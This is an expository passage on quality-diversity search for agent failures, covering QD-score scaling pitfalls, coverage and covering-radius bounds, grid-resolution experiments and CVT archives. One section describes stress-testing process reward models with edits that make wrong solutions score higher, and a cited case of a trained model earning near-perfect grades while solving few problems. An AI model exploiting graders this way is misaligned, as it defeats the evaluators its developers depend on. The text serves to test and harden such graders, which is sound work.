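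This works well when the limits are real and the results use most of the range between them. A failure rate, for example, can't be below 0 or above 1. Limits that are technically correct can still be too wide. Suppose an agent can earn between −10 and 10 at each of 1,000 steps, so its total reward must lie between −10,000 and 10,000. If its actual totals all lie between −300 and 300, every rescaled severity falls between 0.485 and 0.515. Each filled cell adds about a half, so the QD-score is close to half the number of filled cells.

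If the limits are too narrow, some solutions get rescaled values below 0 or above 1, and a newly filled cell with a negative value can again lower the score. A tester could clip values to between 0 and 1, but in failure search, clipping at the top would give the most extreme failures the same value as merely severe ones.

### Scaling by the observed extremes

If nobody knows the limits, researchers can use the lowest and highest fitness they observed. The benchmark by Flageat and colleagues does this. Its walking robots lose fitness for the effort their motors make, so a raw fitness can be negative. The QD-score there is the sum, over all the elites, of:

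- (fitness − lowest fitness) ÷ (highest fitness − lowest fitness)

The formula doesn't specify which solutions the lowest and highest values come from, but in a proof in the appendix they are the limits of a fixed interval that includes the fitness of all individuals from all the variants compared, so every archive has the same scale. Without the proof, a reader could easily assume that the values come from the archive being scored, especially because the paper's next definition, for maximum fitness, uses the highest value in that archive.

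If severities are rescaled using each archive's own minimum and maximum, the QD-score can fall as the archive improves. For example, an archive with failures of severity 5, 9 and 10 has rescaled values of 0, 0.8 and 1, for a score of 1.8. If the search then finds a failure of severity 20 in an empty cell, the first three values become 0, 0.27 and 0.33, and the new failure counts as 1. The score falls to 1.6, even though the new failure is the worst so far.

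Other changes to the same archive have equally odd effects:

| Severities stored | Score with the archive's own extremes | Score with fixed limits of 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5, 9, 10, 20 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 0, 5, 9, 10 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If severities are normalized by the archive's own minimum and maximum, an archive with failures of severity 5, 9 and 10 scores 1.8. Replacing the 5 with a more severe 8 lowers the score to 1.5. Adding a harmless case of severity 0 to the original archive raises it to 2.4, because the lower minimum increases the normalized severity of the other three. With fixed limits starting at 0, the more severe failure would raise the score and the harmless case would leave it unchanged. Normalizing by the archive's own extremes also removes information about overall severity, so failures of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 get the same score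 as failures of 50, 90 and 100. If an archive has only one elite, the formula divides zero by zero.

Taking the extremes from all runs avoids these problems within a study, but the scores then depend on which methods the study included. Suppose archives A and B from the earlier example come from Tools A and B, and the lowest fitness in either tool's runs is 0. Tool A leads by 90 to 80 before division. If the researchers add a third tool that finds one solution of fitness −5, the lowest value becomes −5 and Tool B leads by 180 to 140, although neither archive has changed. A new highest value would shrink all the scores in proportion without changing their order.

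Scores from two studies are therefore on different scales unless both used the same minimum and maximum. If a study publishes those two values and the number of filled cells, a reader can recover the raw sum.

### Dividing by a number of cells

Researchers also divide the QD-score by the total number of cells, N. This doesn't remove the effect of resolution, as the previous section showed, and it doesn't remove the effect of the offset either:

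- per-cell QD-score with offset = S ÷ N − c × visit coverage

An offset of −5 adds five times the visit coverage to the per-cell score. On a map of 40 cells, archive A would score 140 ÷ 40 = 3.5 and archive B 180 ÷ 40 = 4.5, so B still leads.

Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the mean fitness of the elites. An offset shifts every mean by the same amount, so it can't change the order, and A's mean is always 5 higher than B's. But the mean ignores coverage, so an archive containing a single failure of severity 10 would rank above both.

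### Why agent testing is exposed to this

Some measures of how badly an agent did have no natural zero, and negated reward is the most troublesome of these. Suppose a lander gets a reward of 200 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash, so the severities are −200 and 100. One search finds crashes in two cells and nothing else, for a QD-score of 200. Another finds crashes in the same two cells and safe landings in five more, for a score of −800. The second search scores lower even though it found equally severe failures and covered more of the map.

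An offset of −200 fixes this example, because a safe landing then adds nothing and both archives score 600. A tester who didn't know the lowest severity might choose −1,000 as a precaution. The scores would then be 2,200 and 6,200, and nearly two thirds of the second score would come from the five safe landings.

Small changes to the reward can also shift the QD-score. Suppose every run lasts exactly 1,000 steps, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step. Every run earns 1,000 more, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to behave differently. But every negated reward falls by 1,000, so the QD-score falls by 1,000 for each filled cell. If runs can end early, they earn different bonuses depending on their length. This changes the differences in severity between runs, and no single offset can undo it.

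Regret is the gap between the best reward any agent could have earned in a situation and the reward the tested agent earned, so it cannot fall below zero. In practice, a tester may have to estimate the best reward by running another agent, and the estimated regret is negative wherever the tested agent earns more than that agent.

A failure rate also starts at zero, but a tester might care only about rates above some tolerance. On the 6 by 6 grid in the previous section, Tool A has a QD-score of 5.4 from nine failures of severity 0.6, and Tool B has 3.6 from four failures of severity 0.9. If the severities are failure rates and the tester subtracts a tolerance of 0.5 from each, Tool B leads by 1.6 to 0.9.

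When the verdict on each test is yes or no, the QD-score depends on how the tester codes it. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the QD-score is the number of cells with a failure, and the per-cell score is the failure coverage. With 1 for a failure and −1 for a pass, the QD-score is the number of cells with a failure minus the number with only passes. An archive with failures in six cells and only passes in ten scores 6 under the first coding and −4 under the second.

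To make the sum depend only on failures, a tester can subtract the failure threshold from each severity and count negative results as zero. With a crash threshold of 5, the four lander archives that tied at 33 then score 8, 3, 15 and 0, and the one with no crashes comes last. The drawback is that a crash exactly at the threshold also adds nothing, so three of the second archive's six crashes don't count.

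## What a coverage figure says about failures not yet found

Suppose a search has covered 96 per cent of a map's cells, and the developer has repaired every failure it found. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that the worst remaining failure may be as severe as the worst one was before the repairs. Its severity need not fall to about 4 per cent of the earlier level to match the share of cells left uncovered. They also work out what a coverage figure does guarantee, and what else a tester must know to limit the worst case.

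### Three kinds of coverage

A process reward model is a program that grades each step of written reasoning, such as a language model's solution to a maths problem. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution one score (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). Developers use the step grades to choose between solutions and to train other models, so a grader that is easy to fool can do damage. In experiments in *Reward Under Attack*, a model trained to earn high grades received near-perfect ones while solving less than 4 per cent of the maths problems correctly.

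Shihab and Afrin edited correct solutions to make the final answer wrong. They counted an edit as an exploit if the grader scored the edited solution higher than the original. An exploit's severity is the rise in score, between 0 and 1, and MAP-Elites keeps the most severe exploit in each cell.

They report visit coverage and failure coverage separately and add robustness coverage, the share of cells that the developer has repaired and for which someone has established an upper limit on the severity of any remaining failure.

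Robustness coverage is much harder to establish, because a search only gives lower limits. If the worst exploit found in a cell has severity 0.2, the true worst is 0.2 or more, and a cell where the search found nothing may still contain an exploit. In one comparison on a 25-cell map, MAP-Elites found exploits in 10 cells, while an exhaustive pass over the grid with the same number of evaluations found them in 12, so at least two cells that looked safe after the MAP-Elites search were not. If a search after a repair finds nothing, that is evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the severity of any remaining exploits.

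### What the covered fraction guarantees

Let ρ be the share of cells that have been repaired with a valid upper limit of ε. Among the other cells, let U be the worst severity before the repair and ζ the largest increase that the repair causes, since retraining a neural network can make it worse elsewhere. Shihab and Afrin's finite-cell certificate then has three parts:

- worst severity in any cell ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ
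- average over all cells of the worst severity in each ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × (U + ζ)
- share of cells with a severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

The proof bounds the severity of each cell, which is at most ε if the cell is repaired and at most U + ζ otherwise.

For example, suppose the developer has repaired 96 of 100 cells to a limit of 0.02, and the severities of the other four are unknown but cannot exceed 1. The average severity is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.06, and at most four cells have a severity above 0.02, but the worst severity could still be 1.

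This average gives every cell equal weight, which may not match how people use the system. The same proof works with unequal weights. If half of the situations that arise in practice fall in the four unrepaired cells, the limit on the average rises from 0.06 to 0.51.

The covered fraction also doesn't give the chance that the next test will find something new. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a search for new species and estimates that chance directly. One of its methods, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 5,000 independent random tests have left 50 cells with exactly one visit each, the next test has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching a new cell, whether 4 per cent or 40 per cent of the map is still empty. The estimate doesn't apply directly to MAP-Elites, whose tests depend on one another, and it doesn't show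 how severe a new failure could be.

### The worst failure in the last cell

Shihab and Afrin prove that the covered fraction alone does not limit the severity of the worst remaining cell. If a repair perfectly fixes every cell in a map except the one with the worst failure, the worst severity is unchanged. In a large enough map, coverage can still be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, so no formula based only on coverage can guarantee even a small reduction in the worst severity.

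This example may look rigged, because the worst failure is in a cell the search misses. Shihab and Afrin's own proof avoids that objection by giving every cell the same severity, so the worst case is the same whichever cells the search leaves out.

If one cell out of 100 holds the worst failure and a search covers 96 cells at random, the chance of missing that cell is 4 per cent. If ten cells hold equally severe failures, the chance of missing at least one of them is about 35 per cent. Unlike this random search, real searches tend to miss the cells that are hardest to reach, and severe failures may be concentrated there.

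Shihab and Afrin illustrated the problem on an artificial map of 24 by 24 cells, where they knew the severity of every cell. The map had many mild cells and a few smooth peaks of high severity, the highest with a severity of 1. MAP-Elites explored the map by moving one cell at a time. At each checkpoint, the researchers lowered the severity of every cell in the archive to 0.0167 and left the rest unchanged. The last column shows what the worst severity would be if it fell in proportion to coverage.

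| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst severity left | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.0000 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.9542 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.9542 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.6162 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.1490 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.0167 | 0.02 |

Between 55 and 82 per cent coverage, the search added about 155 cells without reducing the worst severity. At 96 per cent, the worst severity was 0.6162, although the average over the map was at most about 0.04. When only one of the 576 cells was left, its severity was still 0.1490, nearly nine times the level in the repaired cells.

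The experiment checks the certificate's arithmetic but does not test a real repair. It is also easier than a real search, because each cell had a single severity, which one visit revealed. In a real archive, the worst remaining failure could be in a cell already visited.

### Distance to the nearest checked case

To put an upper limit on the severity of failures not yet found, a tester needs to know the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any possible test case to the nearest one already checked. It is also called dispersion or fill distance, among other names (Dick, Goda and colleagues, 2025, *On the quasi-uniformity properties of quasi-Monte Carlo point sets and sequences*). The tester also needs a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that severity can change per unit of distance.

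Let r be the covering radius, L the Lipschitz constant and ε the highest severity among the checked cases. Shihab and Afrin's metric-cover theorem is:

- worst severity anywhere ≤ ε + L × r

Every possible case is within distance r of a checked case. The checked case has a severity of at most ε, and severity can rise by at most L × r over that distance, so no possible case has a severity above ε + L × r.

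On the lander from the first section, each test case is a pair of starting forces between −1000 and 1000. Suppose a tester divides this square of forces into 10 by 10 cells and checks the pair at the centre of each. If the distance between two pairs is the larger of their two differences in force, every pair is within 100 of a checked one. If no checked pair has a severity above 1, and severity changes by at most 0.002 per unit of distance, then no pair in the square can have a severity above 1 + 0.002 × 100 = 1.2.

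The idea predates QD search. According to *Improving Simulated Annealing through Derandomization* (2015), Niederreiter showed in 1983 that the true maximum of a Lipschitz function exceeds the best sampled value by at most a constant times the dispersion.

Splitting the cells changes the coverage but not the limit on severity. If the tester splits each of the 100 force cells into nine, the checked forces fill only one piece in nine, and coverage drops from 100 to 11 per cent. The checked forces are the same, so the covering radius is still 100 and the limit is still 1.2.

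Aguilar Martín (2026) proves in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* that if every cell contains a checked case and no cell is wider than a distance *d*, the covering radius is at most *d*. Full coverage of a fine grid therefore puts a tighter limit on the covering radius than full coverage of a coarse one.

The position of the gaps in a map matters as well as their number. Suppose a 50 by 50 map has a checked case at the centre of 96 per cent of its cells, and the 100 empty cells are all away from the edge. If no two empty cells touch, every point on the map is within one cell width of a checked case. If the empty cells form a single 10 by 10 block, the middle of the block is about 5.5 cell widths from the nearest checked case. Coverage is the same in both arrangements, but L × r is more than five times as large in the second.

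The number of tests needed to reduce the covering radius grows quickly with the number of dimensions in a test case. Dick and colleagues explain that with N points in d dimensions, the radius can shrink no faster than in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving it therefore takes about four times as many tests in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

### The test on real graders

Shihab and Afrin also searched for exploits of two real process reward models. Their map had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five amounts of editing. They attacked 107 solutions to school maths problems, with 45 evaluations per solution.

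When the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were averaged, the search found exploits in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest rise in score was 0.294. Most of the exploits padded a wrong solution with harmless-looking checks that scored well and raised the average. When the lowest step score was used instead, which added steps can never raise, the search found only one exploit. The other grader, from RLHFlow, had exploits in all 25 cells, two and a half times the coverage found with Qwen's averaged scores, but its largest rise was just 0.005, less than a fiftieth as large.

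They also put their Qwen results into the metric-cover formula. They set the distance between two cells to 1 if the kinds of edit differed and 0 if not, plus up to 1 for the difference in amount. The largest change in severity per unit of distance in their data was 0.46, and they assumed that a repair would bring every checked cell down to 0.02. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells checked, the covering radius stayed at 1 and the result stayed at 0.48, because at least one kind of edit had no checked cells. With all 25 checked, the radius was 0 and the result fell to 0.02.

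Checking different cells would have helped more than checking more cells. Five cells, one for each kind of edit at the middle amount, have a covering radius of 0.5 under the same distance. The formula then gives 0.02 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 20 per cent coverage yields a better figure than 80 per cent did.

Shihab and Afrin stress that these figures are not guarantees. Two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and someone could invent a kind of edit that is not on the map. A covering radius of 0 over 25 cells therefore doesn't mean they covered every possible way to rewrite a solution.

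They also retrained the Qwen grader on exploits from the archive and attacked it again, using 54 problems held out of training. The average severity of the best exploit for each problem fell by 57 to 72 per cent across three training runs. The worst severity fell less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well, so we can't credit the improvement to the archive's diversity.

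### What a tester seldom knows

The theorem requires a distance between whole test cases, not just between their descriptors. Two landers may touch down at the same place and speed after different starting forces, yet one may tip over while the other stays upright. The starting forces provide a natural distance for the lander, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between two street scenes or two written arguments.

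Even with a suitable distance, the covering radius is difficult to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The survey describes an alternative that averages the distance to the nearest test over a grid of points. This average is easier to compute, but it depends on how fine the grid is and can again hide one large gap.

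The Lipschitz constant is usually unknown too. Comparing sampled cases gives only a lower bound (*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, 2023). A narrow spike of severity between two samples, the kind of failure the tester is worried about, would make the true constant much higher. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for a common type of neural network with two or more layers, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. With three or more layers, even approximating it is NP-hard.

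Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid upper bound for the network, but that bound can be too high to be useful. If the tester of the lander could show only that severity changes by at most 0.1 per unit of force, the limit on severity would be 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, which is above the scale's maximum of 10. The tester would also need a bound for the whole run, because severity depends on the simulator as well as the agent's network.

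Some failures have no finite Lipschitz constant. If a pass counts as 0 and a failure as 1, and the starting force can vary continuously, the severity jumps from 0 to 1 somewhere between a safe force and a failing one. Aguilar Martín studied a similar jump in programs that predict how a simulated cart will move. A tester accepts a program if its predictions match 40 random runs of the cart. If the program and the cart both respond smoothly enough, passing this test limits the prediction error near the starting point to 0.933, with 95 per cent confidence. But a program that left out a wall further along the track could also pass, even though its error at the wall was 4.2. The cart stops abruptly when it hits the wall, so no Lipschitz constant applies there. A planner that relied on this program kept driving the cart into the wall, and only 1.9 per cent of its queries to the program fell in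 a box around the region covered by the 40 runs.

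## Experiments that change the grid resolution

Changing the grid resolution before a MAP-Elites search has two effects. The counting effect is that the same solutions can score differently when they are divided into different cells. The search effect is that the search finds different solutions, because the grid determines which solutions are kept and MAP-Elites builds new solutions only from those. Re-binning a finished set of solutions has only the counting effect.

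Suppose a cell of the lander map holds a crash of severity 6, and the search finds a crash of severity 4 in the same cell at a slightly higher speed. The search discards the milder crash. A finer grid might keep both, and altering the milder one could later lead to a severe crash at a still higher speed. But a finer grid also leaves fewer tests for altering each stored case. After its 1,000 random tests, the lander study had 4,000 left for altering stored cases. MAP-Elites would pick each case about 40 times on average if 100 cells were filled, but only 1.6 times if 2,500 were.

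To separate the two effects, a tester can run the search with each grid, keep every test case, and score both runs on both grids. The difference between one run's scores on the two grids is the counting effect. The difference between the two runs' scores on the same grid is the search effect plus chance variation, which repeated runs would average out.

### 10,000 cells against 250,000

An appendix to *Differentiable Quality Diversity* compares two grids without separating the effects, but the results are still somewhat informative about each. The experiment used the earlier benchmark with uneven descriptors (pairs of sums), but with 1,000 numbers per solution instead of 100. A number counts in full only if it lies between −5.12 and 5.12. Outside those limits its contribution shrinks, so that a 10 counts as about 0.5. This prevents a search from reaching the edge of the map by making a few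 numbers huge. In the "sphere" task, fitness is 100 when every number equals 2.048 and falls with the squared distance from that point.

The experiment compared three algorithms:

- MAP-Elites adds random noise to every number in a stored solution.
- MAP-Elites (line) adds noise and also shifts the solution along the line joining it to a second stored solution.
- CMA-ME draws batches of 36 candidates around a moving point. It ranks candidates that fill new cells first, followed by those that improve a filled cell the most, and moves towards the top of the ranking. If a whole batch leaves the archive unchanged, it restarts from a random elite.

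The table gives the average results after 10,000 iterations. The QD-scores are per cell, so the highest possible score is 100.

| Algorithm | QD-score, 100 by 100 | QD-score, 500 by 500 | Coverage, 100 by 100 | Coverage, 500 by 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 1.04 | 2.37 | 1.17% | 2.86% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 12.21 | 4.96 | 14.32% | 5.82% |
| CMA-ME | 1.08 | 6.82 | 1.21% | 7.74% |

The line variant scored about eleven times as high as CMA-ME on the coarse grid, but CMA-ME came first on the fine grid. The average fitness of the filled cells stayed between about 83 and 89, so the ranking changed because coverage changed.

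The fine grid splits each coarse cell into 25. As shown earlier, re-binning a fixed set of solutions into nested cells can't raise coverage. If CMA-ME had found the same solutions on both grids, its coverage on the fine grid would have been between 0.05 and 1.21 per cent, but it reached 7.74 per cent. Plain MAP-Elites also exceeded its upper limit of 1.17 per cent. The finer grid must therefore have changed what these two searches found. The line variant's 5.82 per cent is within its possible range of 0.57 to 14.32 per cent, so re-binning alone could explain its fall in coverage.

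Merging cells can't lower coverage, so the solutions that CMA-ME found with the fine grid would cover at least 7.74 per cent of the coarse one. When CMA-ME ran on the coarse grid for a million iterations, it covered only 6.03 per cent. Using the finer grid therefore increased its coverage more than running it for a hundred times as many iterations did.

If the fine-grid runs were all scored on the coarse grid, CMA-ME would cover at least 7.74 per cent and the line variant at least 5.82 per cent. These are lower limits, so either algorithm could be ahead. Re-binning the stored solutions would show which one is.

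### Why large cells can hold a search back

*Differentiable Quality Diversity* attributes the coarse-grid results to cells that were too large for the searches to move easily across the map. CMA-ME had a further problem because it restarts whenever a batch fails to change the archive. After each restart, it adds random noise to a random elite, much as MAP-Elites does. Frequent restarts would therefore make the two algorithms behave alike, which fits their nearly equal scores on the coarse grid. With smaller cells, the candidates in a batch land in different cells and restarts become rarer.

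Each descriptor is the sum of 500 numbers between −5.12 and 5.12, so each axis runs from −2,560 to 2,560. A coarse cell is 51.2 units wide and a fine cell is 10.24. MAP-Elites adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number. Much of this noise cancels out in the sum, which typically changes by about 0.5 × √500, or 11 units. That is about a fifth of the width of a coarse cell and slightly more than the width of a fine cell.

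A failure search can have the same problem if small changes to the starting conditions barely move the descriptor. A tester can check for it before a long run by altering some stored cases and counting how often the result lands in a new cell.

### A sweep over 25 resolutions

In their 2023 paper on CMA-MAE, a successor to CMA-ME, Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested four algorithms at 25 resolutions and compared the final per-cell QD-scores. They used the simulated robot arm and three versions of the uneven benchmark, this time with 100 numbers per solution.

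CMA-ME scored worse as the cells got larger, while MAP-Elites and its line variant scored worse as they got smaller. Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute the drop with smaller cells to there being more elites to alter. CMA-MAE's score stayed about the same.

Splitting every cell can't raise the per-cell score of a fixed set of solutions, so the decline of the two MAP-Elites variants on finer grids could be partly or even wholly a result of how the score is counted. The search itself must have contributed to CMA-ME's improvement on finer grids, at least between nested grids. CMA-MAE must have kept filling the region it reached as the cells shrank, because its score held steady even though a finer grid creates new empty cells unless the search fills them.

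Plain MAP-Elites did better with smaller cells in the 2021 experiment but worse with them here, probably because the solutions are shorter. Each solution has 100 numbers instead of 1,000, so the same noise moves the descriptor by about 0.7 of a cell on a 100 by 100 grid, compared with 0.2 in the 2021 experiment. The search could already move between cells, so it had less to gain from smaller ones.

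Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed CMA-ME's rule of restarting after an unsuccessful batch so that they could compare how CMA-ME and CMA-MAE rank candidates. That rule therefore can't explain CMA-ME's poor scores on coarse grids in the sweep. The researchers suggest that a small archive changes too quickly for CMA-ME to adapt.

This setting affected the ranking even at a single resolution. On the 100 by 100 sphere task, CMA-ME scored 36.50 and MAP-Elites 41.64. With the old restart rule and its usual way of selecting candidates, CMA-ME scored 45.07 and moved ahead of MAP-Elites. A ranking at one resolution can therefore depend on details that aren't clear from an algorithm's name.

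### Adjusting CMA-MAE to the grid

CMA-MAE gives each cell a threshold that a new solution must beat. Whenever a solution succeeds, the threshold moves part of the way towards its fitness. The learning rate, a, sets how far it moves:

- new threshold = (1 − a) × old threshold + a × fitness

Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and the search keeps finding solutions of fitness 100 in the same cell. CMA-ME would record an improvement of 100 for the first and none for the rest. With a learning rate of 0.5, CMA-MAE records improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. It therefore stays longer in a promising region, but gradually moves away from cells it has visited often.

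The resolution matters because smaller cells receive fewer visits. If a tester goes from 100 by 100 to 200 by 200 cells, the same solutions give each cell about a quarter as many visits. Each visit must then move the threshold as far as four visits did before. With a rate of 0.01, four visits leave 0.99⁴, or about 96.06 per cent, of the gap between the threshold and the fitness. One visit to a smaller cell should therefore close the remaining 3.94 per cent, which requires a rate of 0.0394. In general, if the new grid has r times as many cells:

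- new learning rate = 1 − (1 − a)ʳ

| Grid | r | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| 100 by 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 200 by 200 | 4 | 0.0394 |
| 500 by 500 | 25 | 0.222 |

Fontaine and Nikolaidis derive the formula by requiring the average threshold to be the same on both grids after the same number of additions. They assume that the additions are spread evenly over the cells and that every solution has the same fitness. They conjecture that the formula also works for convex objectives, but do not prove it. The tester still has to find a good rate for the first grid.

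The sweep used the formula at every resolution, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed to CMA-MAE's stability. A separate test on the 100 by 100 sphere task suggests that the exact rate is not critical, except at the extremes. CMA-MAE scored 62.65, 64.86 and 60.42 with rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but only 5.82 with a rate of 0 and 37.01 with a rate of 1.

### Where the invariance fails

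Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe CMA-MAE as the first QD algorithm that is invariant to archive resolution, but their appendix reports an exception. They again used solutions of 1,000 numbers and ran each algorithm once at each of ten resolutions, from 50 by 50 to 500 by 500. On the uneven benchmark, CMA-MAE's score was stable from 200 by 200 upwards but dropped sharply on coarser grids, where whole batches of candidates landed in one cell and the algorithm got no information about which way it was moving across the map. On the robot arm, where some joints move the tip much more than others, its score was stable at every resolution.

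In the same appendix, the line variant of MAP-Elites did better on the uneven benchmark with a 100 by 100 grid than with coarser or finer ones. Someone who tested only at 100 by 100 would have seen the line variant at its best and CMA-MAE below its stable range.

The test budget also limits the invariance. In the main experiments, each algorithm had 15 samplers that each produced 36 solutions per iteration for 10,000 iterations. This gives 5.4 million evaluations, or 540 for every cell of a 100 by 100 grid. The lander study had only 5,000 runs, which could cover at most 2 per cent of a 500 by 500 grid at any learning rate.

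CMA-MAE's lead over other algorithms changes with the grid resolution even where its own score is stable, because the other algorithms' scores change. A study that reports how far CMA-MAE beats MAP-Elites therefore has to state the resolution.

### From benchmark functions to agents

The experiments so far used mathematical functions and a simulated arm, and none tested a learned agent. A tester can't use their results to choose a resolution for a failure search, where runs are often slow and noisy and most cases may be harmless.

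Zhao and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, come closer to that setting. They extended CMA-MAE to pursue several objectives at once. In one task, the search designed kitchens for a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two programmed agents cook and deliver meals together. It looked for kitchens where the agents earned little reward and much of the floor was empty. The descriptor recorded how unevenly the agents divided the work of fetching ingredients and plates.

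Each cell held up to ten kitchens with different trade-offs between difficulty and empty space. A cell's score was the area its kitchens covered on a plot of these two objectives, up to 10,000. The new algorithm averaged about 2,320 over all cells, and its closest rival, an extension of MAP-Elites called MOME, averaged about 2,260. The difference was not statistically significant, and both algorithms covered 44 per cent of the cells.

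Zhao and Nikolaidis used 1,000 cells in all these comparisons, so the results don't show whether the tie would hold with a different number. They varied the learning rate on a version of the sphere task. With a rate of 0.02, the search stayed near its starting cells because the thresholds there rose too slowly to drive it elsewhere. The conversion formula would turn CMA-MAE's rate of 0.01 on 10,000 cells into 0.001 on 1,000 cells, which is lower still. The new algorithm updates its thresholds differently, so a tester can't assume that the formula applies to it.

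The kitchen search had a budget of 80,000 designs, each tried four times because the agents sometimes acted at random. On the map with 1,000 cells, this allowed an average of 80 designs per cell, and both algorithms filled 44 per cent of the cells. On a 500 by 500 grid, the same budget could have filled at most 32 per cent.

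## Archives divided by centroidal Voronoi tessellation

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of axes, so a grid with ten intervals on each of ten axes has ten billion cells. The tester can use fewer intervals but still has little control over the total, since two per axis give 1,024 cells, three give 59,049 and four give more than a million. With a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT), the tester chooses the number of cells directly, however many axes there are.

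### How the cells are made

A Voronoi tessellation divides a space into cells around a set of points called centres. Each cell is the part of the space nearer to its own centre than to any other. The tessellation is centroidal if every centre is also the average position of its cell, which tends to spread the centres evenly.

Exact tessellations are hard to compute in many dimensions. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm*, approximate one with k-means, a standard clustering method:

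1. Scatter a large number of random points over the descriptor space.
2. Place k centres at random.
3. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
4. Move each centre to the average position of its points.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centres settle, then keep the centres and discard the points.

All of this happens before the search begins. The search runs as ordinary MAP-Elites, except that it assigns each test case to the cell with the nearest centre.

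The division into cells is only roughly even. In one experiment, Vassiliades and colleagues placed 10,000 centres using 100,000 random points, an average of ten per cell. They report that the clustering does not need to be very precise when there are thousands of cells.

Other methods can produce the centres, and pyribs' *Releases* page lists support for alternatives from version 0.7.0. *Computation of Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations in High Dimensional spaces* (2022) combines centres along separate axes, so the number of cells is the product of the numbers per axis, as in a grid. For example, 60 centres on one axis and 50 on another give 3,000 cells. The paper's three-dimensional example has 16 centres per axis, or 4,096 in all, and looks much like a grid. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "CVT" alone how a study divided the space.

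### Mazes and six-legged robots

Vassiliades and colleagues first compared CVT and grid archives on a simulated robot that had to reach the centre of a maze. The simplest descriptor was the robot's final position, given as two numbers. The others recorded its position at 5, 10, 25, 125 or 500 moments, giving up to 1,000 numbers. Every CVT archive had 5,000 cells. A grid was feasible only for the three shortest descriptors. For the next one, with 50 numbers, a grid with only two intervals per axis would have needed 4,096 terabytes of memory.

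The table shows the median share of cells filled over 30 runs of 200,000 evaluations each.

| Numbers in the descriptor | Grid cells | Grid coverage | CVT coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | not feasible | – | 38% |
| 1,000 | not feasible | – | 36% |

Going from two numbers to 20 sharply reduced the grid's coverage, even though the grid filled more cells, roughly 5,000 instead of about 3,600. With 20 numbers, the CVT archive filled only about 2,000 cells, but its coverage was 80 times as high as the grid's.

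Coverage and QD-score both depend on the descriptor and on the division into cells, so Vassiliades and colleagues did not use them to judge the archives. To find out whether the archives contained useful kinds of variety, they built 16 new mazes, each with a single open route to the goal, and ran the stored controllers in all of them. In every maze and for every type of archive, the best controller typically came within 10 units (the robot's radius) of the goal, in an arena 1,000 units wide. By this test, the archives with 0.5 per cent coverage were about as useful as those with 40 per cent.

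The second experiment produced a clear difference. The task was to make a six-legged robot walk as fast as possible. The test was to remove one leg at a time and rerun the stored controllers. The shortest descriptor recorded how long each leg touched the ground, while the longer ones used the controller's settings. All the CVT archives had 10,000 cells. The speeds are medians for the best controller, in metres per second.

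| Numbers in the descriptor | Grid cells | Intact, grid | Intact, CVT | Leg missing, grid | Leg missing, CVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 531,441 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 36 | not feasible | – | 0.44 | – | 0.32 |

Vassiliades and colleagues explain that in a grid with millions of small cells, many of the elites that become parents have had few competitors and walk slowly. With only 10,000 cells, each elite has had to beat more competitors, so the average parent is better.

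The comparison changes both the shape and the number of the cells, and the number seems to matter more. With six numbers, where the two archives were closest in size, the best speeds were nearly equal. With a leg missing, 21.3 per cent of the grid's controllers reached 0.2 metres per second, against 13.3 per cent of the CVT's. Vassiliades and colleagues think this is probably because the grid had about one and a half times as many cells. When they varied the number of CVT cells from 10 to 100,000, the best speed of the intact robot fell significantly only at 100,000. With a leg missing, 10,000 cells gave the best results and 10 the worst.

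### Equal numbers of cells, unequal widths

A fixed number of cells does not fix how different two failures must be to count separately. If each axis runs from 0 to 1 and k cells divide the space equally, each cell has a volume of 1/k. A cube of that volume in d dimensions has sides of length:

- typical cell width = k^(−1/d)

Voronoi cells are not cubes, so this is only a guide to their size. The table gives the width for 10,000 cells and the number of cells needed for a width of a tenth of each axis.

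| Numbers in the descriptor | Width with 10,000 cells | Cells needed for a width of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 100 |
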